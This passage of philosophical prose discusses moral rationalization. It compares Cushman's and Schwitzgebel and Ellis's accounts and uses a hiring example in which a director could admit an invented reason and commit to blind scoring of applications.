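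People are also more likely to notice rationalization in others than in themselves. If Sara and Camila each think the other is rationalizing, each will trust the other less and treat the other's distrust as further evidence of bias. A fair critic should therefore apply the same tests to people she agrees with as to people she disagrees with.

Cushman's view and this one conflict less than they seem to. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that someone with a reliable intuition may reasonably look for an argument to support it afterwards. Their definition of rationalization excludes such cases, whereas Cushman's includes them. But in practice, a person usually can't tell by introspection whether her choice came from a reliable instinct or a prejudice.

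The director can get most of the benefits without claiming that the invented reason was her real one. The infant's belief that heights are dangerous would be just as useful if treated as a guess to test. The director could tell Arya that she had thought experience decided the matter, but that Arya's experience was as good as Tim's, so something else must have influenced her decision. She could then promise that two people will score future applications before they see any names. Her colleagues could hold her to that promise as easily as to an invented reason, and Arya would have grounds to ask for a new decision.
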